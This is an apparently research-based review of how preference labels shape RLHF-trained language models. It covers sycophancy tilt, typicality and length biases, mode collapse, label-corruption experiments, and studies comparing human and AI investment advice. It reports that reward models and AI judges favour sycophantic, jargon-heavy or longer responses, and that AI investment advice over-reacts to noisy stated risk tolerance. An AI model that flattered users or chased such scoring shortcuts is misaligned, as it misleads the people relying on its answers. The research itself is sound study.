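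Shapira and colleagues proved these relationships for unlimited labels and a policy that reaches the optimum. If the labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the tilt has to exceed a bound that depends on how poor the fit is. It is less certain why annotators would favour agreement. They may want to be supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. If they are right, developers face a trade-off in choosing who labels responses to questions like the one about $20,000. Askers know their own savings and temperament, which other annotators don't, but they may also be the most likely to reward a response for agreeing with them.

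In the experiments, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had the higher average score, and less common on the others. This supports the account of how training amplifies a tilt in the rewards. The experiments began with finished reward models, so they don't show that a tilt in the labels caused the tilt in the rewards.

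Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the policy that would stop training from increasing agreement. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. They have not tested it, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. On the $20,000 question, the detector would also need to distinguish flattery from sound advice when a response recommends instalments to someone who already prefers them.

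### Typicality, length and other tie-breakers

Agreement can break a tie only if the user has revealed an opinion, whereas typicality, or how closely a text resembles what people usually write, could influence almost any comparison. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per token that a base model, which has had no training on preferences, gave to each response.

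More typical responses tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred familiar things and judged easy-to-read text more truthful. But when two responses are equally correct, the more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, and annotators would then have good reason to call it more helpful.

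If typicality does act as a tie-breaker, it reinforces whatever the starting model already favours. Among equally good responses, the best policy becomes

π(response) ∝ π_start(response)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers, A 60% of the time and B 40%. With α = 0.57, training would raise A's share to 65% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.1. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula uses the probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token averages.

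Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five other features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then to rewrite the results without it. Comparing the two rewritten versions helped separate the feature's effect from that of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and AI judges.

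The reward models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. They differed from the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, least often on lists, which people also liked, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response used lists, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Reward models could have learned these features as shortcuts to a high score. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices, but −0.12 with people's.

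The percentages can make reward models look more biased than they are. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% lean correctly would give jargon a bonus of only about 0.18, but with everything else equal, it would score the jargon version higher in 100% of pairs. Close pairs can also inflate the measured disagreement. For four of the five features, people could answer "tie", but the formula counted a model as disagreeing with them if it preferred the exaggerated version and the human majority did not. Still, the small bonus matters in training, because at β = 0.1 it is enough to turn an even start into an 85:15 preference for jargon.

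Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. For these two features, the original reward models had chosen the exaggerated version no more often than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

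### Do the labels or the objective narrow the output?

Language models often give less varied responses after learning from preferences, an effect researchers call mode collapse. In one example from Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026), a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke each time. They blame typicality bias in the labels, which they argue could narrow the output even with a perfect reward model and perfect training. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training objective narrows output even without biased labels.

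GX-Chen and colleagues point out that developers often set β, the weight on the KL penalty, as low as 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that started with the same probability. A 55:45 preference would have the same effect whether it was genuine or came from a bias towards longer responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing of responses to the goal of maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it.

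The two explanations can be reconciled. When two responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the ratio between their starting probabilities at any β. The policy therefore narrows among equally good responses only if their scores differ, which can happen because of a tie-breaker or, when there are few labels, by chance. The objective determines how much that difference grows. Removing typicality bias would stop training from systematically favouring conventional answers, but a low β could still make the policy settle on whichever answer happened to score slightly higher.

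The proposed remedies differ more. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold is equally likely. If both answers to the $20,000 question passed the threshold, the policy would give each half the time, whether 52% or 75% of people preferred A. Zhang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and ask it for several responses with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, which suggests that training had not erased the alternatives. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this technique worked no better than asking for a list of all the answers.

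Models can also lose variety before training on preference labels, during supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that models wrote less varied stories when fine-tuned on more examples. They attribute this to the narrow range of the examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level of variety. Together, the studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning reproduces the variety in its data, whether that is low or high.

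In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety two versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, lost at each training stage. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version learned from long reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct version also learned from a broader set of examples. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

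| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct version, which had more variety before that step. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. However, their stories were only about as good as the base model's, while the Think and Instruct versions' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the reduction remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

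Other work attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's repeated stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

The Olmo results don't show how much of the DPO loss came from human tie-breakers. GPT models labeled some of the Instruct version's DPO pairs, and the two versions differed in their prompts and examples as well as their labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers have to change only the labels.

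## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference labels by corrupting them on purpose. They take a preference dataset, swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs, and train a model on the result. They keep the prompts, responses and training method the same, and evaluate every model on the same uncorrupted test. Repeating this with different shares of swapped pairs shows how quickly performance falls as the labels get worse.

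Reversing labels imitates mistakes better than it imitates close pairs. If 95% of people prefer one response, reversing the label usually makes it wrong. If people are evenly split on the $20,000 question, reversing the label replaces one arbitrary choice with another and makes the data no worse.

### The cost of random reversals

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They defined the better response in each pair as the one that a reward model with 11 billion parameters scored higher, so they knew the correct label for every pair. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model on the resulting data with DPO. The reward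 model then compared the smaller model's new responses with those it had given before DPO, so a win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were reversed, reversing another ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse, presumably because random labels still push the model away from its starting point. The pattern was the same for summaries of Reddit posts and for Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Raising β, which keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, generally did not reduce the damage.

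The steep fall near 50% is expected from the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, since labels with a 40% flip rate are worth only about 4% as many error-free labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward models. The researchers replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing 25%. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, was 80.4% with 25% of the labels replaced, 75.7% with 50% replaced, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them replaced. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than in the other categories.

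### Accuracy and confidence

The results in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) look more reassuring. They reversed labels in four public datasets: Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained four reward models on each dataset and found that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept when 30% were reversed.

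| Starting model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the losses, because random guessing is already right half the time. Suppose a reward model was 70% accurate with the original labels, which is 20 points above chance. If it kept 90% of that accuracy, it would be 63% accurate and would have lost 7 of those 20 points. If it kept 78.9%, it would be about 55% accurate and would have lost about 15 of them.

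In this test, the plain 7-billion-parameter model lost more performance than the two smaller ones on every dataset. The chat version did much better on Anthropic's data, but Meta had already trained it on part of that data.

Shen and colleagues also found that as they reversed more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of flipping to favour the other response. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a model can lose most of its confidence while its accuracy changes little.

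For UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels cut the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model had been overconfident. But a model that gave 50% to every pair would have no calibration error on this measure and would be useless. Lower confidence is appropriate for the two answers about the $20,000, but random reversals also lower it for pairs where one answer is plainly wrong.

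### When the reward margin halves

Wu measured accuracy and confidence in a larger experiment on Anthropic's data, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu trained DeBERTa five times and Gemma 2 three times at each rate to average out random variation.

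The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, a loss of 17.4 points. The average reward margin, how far the chosen response outscored the rejected one, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

A shrinking margin is not necessarily a sign of damage, because reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model should get smaller as labels become less consistent. With unlimited data, the gap would halve at a flip rate of about 15% for a pair that 95% of people agree on, and at 25% for a 55% preference. The smaller model's result is therefore close to what the theory predicts. The larger model's margin halved at a higher flip rate than it would in a perfectly fitted model, but that rate is uncertain because Wu estimated it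 from a fitted curve with no measurements between 30% and 50%.

Developers can also compensate for smaller gaps by lowering β, but this would not restore the order of the responses, which changed even at low flip rates. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model chose differently from the model trained on clean labels on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened without any corruption, because two training runs on the same labels rarely produce identical models.

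A developer would probably overlook a 0.9-point drop, because two accuracy figures from a test of this size can differ that much by chance. Comparing the two models' choices pair by pair is more sensitive. In Wu's tests, this method detected a 10% flip rate in 64% of comparisons and a 20% flip rate in all of them. But it requires a model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had clean labels would use them for training in the first place.

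Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's annotators and its researchers. If both groups made random errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Reversing a wrong label corrects it, so random reversals raise the error rate by less than the share of labels reversed. If 15% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 16% at random would leave about 26% wrong.

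### Picking the best of 64 responses

To test whether worse reward models lead to worse responses, Wu had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked its highest-scoring response from the first 2, 4, 8 and so on up to all 64. Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels.

The model trained on the original labels picked responses that scored 0.335 higher than a random response, though this gain is probably too high because the same model supplied the standard for judging it. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, including the one trained at a 50% flip rate, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of responses grew. Those scores could not fall, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first two. A developer who watched only those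 scores would see steady progress even when the responses were not improving.

The model trained at a flip rate of 50% tended to rank longer responses higher, rather than ranking at random. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. Wu compares this with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%, where nearly all the scores were close together.

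The increase up to 30% suggests that noisy labels obscure a simple feature like length less than they obscure subtler signs of quality. At 50% the labels no longer favour long or short responses, so the ordering probably came from the model's initial state or from chance patterns in the data. The differences in score were tiny, but picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the order. Among equally good answers about the $20,000, such a model would tend to select a long one.

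### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, by reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins or the 30% with the smallest. Both reward models kept most of what they learned when the large-margin pairs were reversed, but lost nearly all of it when the small-margin pairs were. After the small-margin reversal, the smaller model's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the large-margin reversal and 44% after reversing half of all labels at random. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones.

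If the small-margin pairs had really been close, the result should have been the opposite. With 1,000 pairs in which 52% of people prefer the first response, about 520 labels would favor the more popular response and 480 the other. Reversing every label would swap those counts, which hardly changes what a model can learn. But reversing 1,000 pairs with 95% support would turn about 950 correct labels into wrong ones.

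Reversing the small-margin pairs did so much harm that their original labels must have contained a consistent signal. The margins were probably small because a reward model could not tell the responses apart, even though people could. This would fit the results for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where small reward gaps did not identify the pairs that divided annotators. It doesn't explain why reversing the large-margin pairs did so little harm. That may depend on which model's margins Wu used to sort the pairs, which the paper doesn't specify.

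Reversing every label in a group is also a poor imitation of indecision. Undecided annotators would reverse about half of the labels on small-margin pairs, at random. Reversing all of them creates a consistent error that a model can learn as a rule. A closer imitation would replace the labels on small-margin pairs with coin tosses and leave the rest alone.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error. They reversed labels at random, simulated annotators who were more likely to err when the two responses had similar scores, and simulated annotators who misjudged each response's score by a random amount. The last two put most of the errors on close pairs, but all three did about the same harm at the same overall flip rate.

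Gao and colleagues tested different kinds of errors from Wu, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. In all three of Gao and colleagues' simulations, the correct label remained the more likely one for each pair, except where errors reached 50%. In Wu's targeted test, nearly a third of the pairs were certain to receive the wrong label. Errors mostly weaken the signal if the correct label remains more likely, but they teach the model a false preference if they make the wrong label more likely across a recognisable group of pairs.

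Some of the simulated errors were ordinary disagreement that a reward model can learn from. Gao and colleagues simulated some annotators who erred more often when two answers had close scores, and varied how random these annotators' choices were. At the settings closest to the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule, about 20% of the labels on summaries and 30% of those on Anthropic's prompts favored the lower-scoring answer. A standard reward model assumes roughly this much disagreement and uses it to estimate how large the reward gaps are.

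The kind of error mattered more when the researchers tried to remove it. Discarding pairs with small score gaps did not help with random reversals, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. It clearly helped with the other two kinds of error, even though the setting that worked best removed more than half of the data. The filter relied on the same reward model that defined the correct answers, so a developer without such a model could expect a smaller benefit.

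*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label errors that depend on features of the responses, such as length. As the researchers reversed more labels, plain DPO and the related method SimPO got worse faster than the methods designed to resist noise.

### The comparison with image recognition

Neural networks can learn from far worse labels than these, which is a reason to doubt that annotators' mistakes matter much. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. The best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. With ten random labels for each correct one, another network correctly classified 85% of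 a set of small colour photographs.

Preference data differs partly because it has fewer options. Random errors in digit labels are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right digit can be the most common label with only 11% of the total. When annotators choose between two responses, every error goes to the same wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half of the labels. In that case, adding 100 random labels for each correct one would give a flip rate of 49.5%.

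Rolnick and colleagues also kept the number of correct labels fixed and added random ones, whereas reversing labels in a preference dataset leaves fewer correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, their networks needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the required dataset grew from 22,000 to 510,000 labels, in line with the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule.

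The usual objection to the argument from image recognition is that human errors are not random. Rolnick and colleagues tested errors that favoured particular wrong digits, and the networks still learned the correct digits as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. But these errors depended only on which digit the image showed. If a labeller called every faint 7 a 1, the network would learn to do the same, however many images it was trained on. Preference labels can contain this kind of error, for example if most annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

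The ability that makes networks robust to random label noise also makes them sensitive to slight systematic bias in the labels. A network that can learn the correct digit when its label is only one percentage point more common than chance can also learn a slight preference for longer answers.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that error rates differ from pair to pair. In their first example, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM, so annotators have little room to disagree. In their second, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. The researchers accept that both of these responses are reasonable, but their method still assumes that one is truly preferred and treats labels for the other as noise. This makes sense if the developer has decided that practical help should come first. Otherwise,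 correcting the "noise" would impose a ranking that the annotators don't share.

### Estimates for public datasets

To use any of these results, a developer needs to know how many labels are already wrong. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of the error rate for people, AI judges and reward models, and most fell between 20% and 40%. These estimates measure disagreement with a reference such as expert opinion, so a different but reasonable choice counts as an error.

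A team that overlaps with CleanRM's tried a method that needs no experts. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that disagree with a trained classifier's predictions, and calculated the fraction of samples flagged.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
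| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's data | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The range is so wide partly because the labels mean different things. The first three datasets contain ratings of individual responses, which a classifier can often predict from the text. Anthropic's labels record only which of two responses won. The 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu used, so the researchers seem to have treated each response as a separate sample. A classifier would then have to predict whether a response won without seeing the other one. A good response that lost to a better one could easily be flagged, even though its label was right. The 39.0% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's annotators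 chose wrongly that often.

A low share of flagged labels doesn't show that annotators agree, either. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, while annotators disagreed on 24% of pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2. A classifier also won't flag a bias that runs through the whole dataset, because it learns to predict the biased labels.

Estimates of label error in the same dataset can differ widely depending on how researchers define a correct label. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check for pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. The annotators had marked the safer of two responses, which could still be harmful, so a correct comparison could fail this check. In the part of Anthropic's data that the researchers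 checked, the rejected response was safe in 87.2% of pairs, often because the annotator had rejected it for being less helpful. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8% of the Anthropic pairs passed the filter.

Serious errors can also go unnoticed for months. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

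### Larger models and real ambiguity

Most of the reward models in these experiments are small compared with those that companies use, which according to Wu typically have between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Wu's larger model kept its margins at higher flip rates than the smaller one, but in Shen and colleagues' tests the plain 7-billion-parameter model was the least robust. A larger model may be better at extracting a weak signal, but also at memorising wrong labels or learning subtle shortcuts.

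Pan and colleagues included models with up to 72 billion parameters in their optimal transport study, but they kept the large models fixed and trained only a small network on their output. The large models therefore could not memorise the corrupted labels. Gao and colleagues used DPO, and Wu selected from responses that a model had already written, so neither tested reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses and may produce some that a corrupted reward model badly overrates.

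Most of these experiments also have no way to represent a tie. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested reversed labels and ties separately, on language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They define a tie as a pair whose label gives too little information about which response is better. They argue that a model should learn the opposite of a reversed label, but that a tie should not push it strongly in either direction. A developer who treats the $20,000 pair as a possible reversal can only train the model to recommend investing at once or to recommend instalments, even though the evidence supports scoring the two about equally.

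## Investment advice: studies of a question with several reasonable answers

Investment advice is useful for separating the sources of disagreement because researchers can vary them one at a time. They can give the same client to different advisers, change one of the client's answers, or reword a recommendation without changing its substance. Most of these studies record how much of a client's savings an adviser would put in stocks, not which of two responses an annotator prefers. But anyone who labels the $20,000 pair makes a similar judgment about how much risk someone else should take.

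### Advisers and their own portfolios

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, used the accounts of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers to study what predicts a client's risky share, the proportion of the portfolio held in equities. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients had a risky share of about 40%, and the most risk-tolerant about 80%. But clients with the same risk tolerance held very different portfolios. Risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and the other recorded traits together explained only 13% of the variation in risky share.

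Adding the adviser's identity raised the share of variation explained to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk to one at the 75th changed a client's risky share by 20 percentage points.

Clients choose their advisers, so an adviser with cautious portfolios may simply attract cautious clients. To test this, the researchers looked at clients who had changed advisers. Everything about a client that stayed the same over time, whether or not the firm had recorded it, explained 30% of the variation. Adding the adviser raised the figure to 45%, so the choice of adviser made a difference even for the same client. The 30% also suggests that the firm's records leave out much of what distinguishes clients.

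More than half of the advisers kept their own investments at the firm where they worked. For this group, the share of the adviser's own portfolio held in risky assets was by far the strongest predictor of the clients' risky shares, even after controlling for the characteristics of advisers and clients. In a preference dataset, an annotator who invests every bonus on the day it arrives might similarly choose response A for every asker. If a few annotators supply most of the labels, their habits will look like a general preference.

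Account data cannot show whether advisers' recommendations reflect their beliefs or the commissions they earn. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) removed the sales incentive and the matching of clients to advisers. In 2015 they showed random profiles of fictional investors to 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public who had passed a short test of financial knowledge. Each participant said how much each of five investors should hold in risky assets for retirement.

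The professionals and the public both sensibly recommended less risk for older, more risk-averse and less experienced investors, and more for those with higher incomes. But participants who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to others. This was as true of the public as of the professionals, so commissions can't fully explain the Canadian pattern.

### Ten clients and seven portfolios

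*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared human advisers with AI models on identical cases. In 2019 and 2020, 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional clients, including their age, wealth, income, investment experience and lifestyle, and chose one of seven portfolios for each, numbered from safest to riskiest. The researchers later gave the same cases to GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. In one version of the prompt, they also described one of the human advisers, including that adviser's own investments, and told the model to answer as that person but disregard any personal bias.

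| Who chose | Average portfolio (1 to 7) | Agreement with individual advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 3.68 | – |
| GPT-4o, client only | 3.50 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, with adviser's profile | 2.81 | 0.33 |
| Gemini, client only | 2.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini, with adviser's profile | 3.02 | 0.25 |

The last column gives Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of choices are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was low in every version, and the models' choices were more cautious than the advisers' on average. But each comparison used a single adviser's choice, and no model's choices can closely match those of 190 advisers who disagree among themselves. The advisers' choices had a standard deviation of 1.58 steps, though this figure pools all ten clients, so it includes differences between the clients as well as disagreement about each one.

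Baeckström and Matkovskyy treat the models' caution as a cost. They estimate that a client who invested 100,000 on the advice of the most cautious version would have about 49,000 less after 20 years than one who followed the average adviser. The estimate depends on assumed returns and uses the advisers' average as the standard. A client who would panic in a crash might reasonably accept the lower return.

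The advisers' own portfolios had a narrower influence here than in the Canadian accounts. Advisers with riskier investments were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios, but their choices among the safer ones hardly differed from their colleagues'. When the prompt described an adviser with risky investments, Gemini showed a similar pattern but GPT-4o didn't, although the prompt included an instruction to disregard personal bias. Depending on the model, a developer who gives an AI annotator a human persona may therefore add that persona's investment preferences to the labels.

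### When clients change their answers

Clients also add variation, because they don't always describe themselves the same way twice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which interviewers asked US households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four answers ranging from none to substantial. Of the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009.

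The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely moved, which rules out a general shift in one direction. The researchers also used a European study that asked 171 people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and asked them again six months later, with no crisis in between. 36% of them changed their rating by at least two points.

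Bakshi and colleagues then measured how such changes affect AI advice. They wrote profiles of 800 of the US households, giving age, education, income, wealth and the answer to the risk question. They asked seven AI models what percentage of its financial assets each household should hold in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, leaving everything else the same. The table shows the average change in the recommendation, in percentage points.

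| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models were consistent when the prompt stayed the same, so almost all of the change came from the client's answer. When the researchers described 100 other households as rating their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon.

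Advice changed most for households under 40, by 20.4 points on average, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their answers also had more effect on the models' advice, because the models recommended fairly low stock holdings for older clients even at the highest risk ratings.

Human advisers seem to rely less than AI models on a client's stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by the German team, which found that an AI model's advice was about three times as sensitive to it as advice from professionals or the public. Human advisers' own preferences influence their advice, whereas any noise in the client's answer carries through to the models' advice.

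### Correcting for an unreliable answer

Advice should change to some extent when the answer does, because the answer carries some information about the client. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues borrow a method from psychological testing. If answers are partly noise, an unusual answer is probably somewhat more extreme than the client's real attitude. A careful adviser would therefore move it towards the answer that people of similar age, income and wealth typically give:

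estimated attitude = typical answer + λ × (client's answer − typical answer).

The weight λ (lambda) is 1 if the answer is perfectly reliable and 0 if it adds nothing to the other facts. The researchers calculate it as

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ (rho) is the answer's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. The researchers estimate it at 0.47, the correlation between the two rounds of answers. R², the share of the variation that the adviser could predict from the client's other facts, was 0.21. This leaves 0.79 of the variation unpredicted, of which 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 reflects real differences, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or 0.33.

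Suppose people like the client typically answer 2 on the four-level scale, and the client answers 3. The best estimate of the client's attitude is then 2.33. If the client answers 2 the next time, the estimate falls by only a third of a level.

To turn this into a stock percentage, the researchers needed to know how each model would respond to a fully reliable answer, so they repeated the test with a note saying that people almost always give the same answer again. Without the note, five models reacted to the answer about as strongly as they did with it, and the two Claude models reacted 77% and 89% as strongly. If the response with the note shows how each model converts attitude into stocks, the models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

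This conclusion is less certain than the changes themselves, because it treats every changed answer as noise. If reliability is 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, the advice changed 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as it should have. If reliability is 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, the excess almost disappears for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and is 30–50% for the other models. The correction only makes each model's advice consistent with the model's own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, and doesn't show how much anyone should hold in stocks.

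Fitting a reward model closely to one label per pair involves the same mistake, because it gives a single answer full weight.

### A warning and a clarifying question

Bakshi and colleagues tried warning the models that the answer was unreliable, adding a line that said about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again. This reduced the average change in advice by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models. But it also shifted the advice for cautious clients towards a standard mixed portfolio. On average, the models recommended 22% stocks to clients who had said they would take no financial risk, up from 4% without the warning. That could help clients who had ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the preferences of those who had answered accurately.

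The researchers then tested whether a clarifying question could distinguish the two. They showed the models 200 of the households, each with an earlier answer and a new answer one level away. When asked about the difference, the client said either that the new answer was a mistake or that the change was deliberate.

| What the model had | Unwanted change after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with no help |
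|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| A warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
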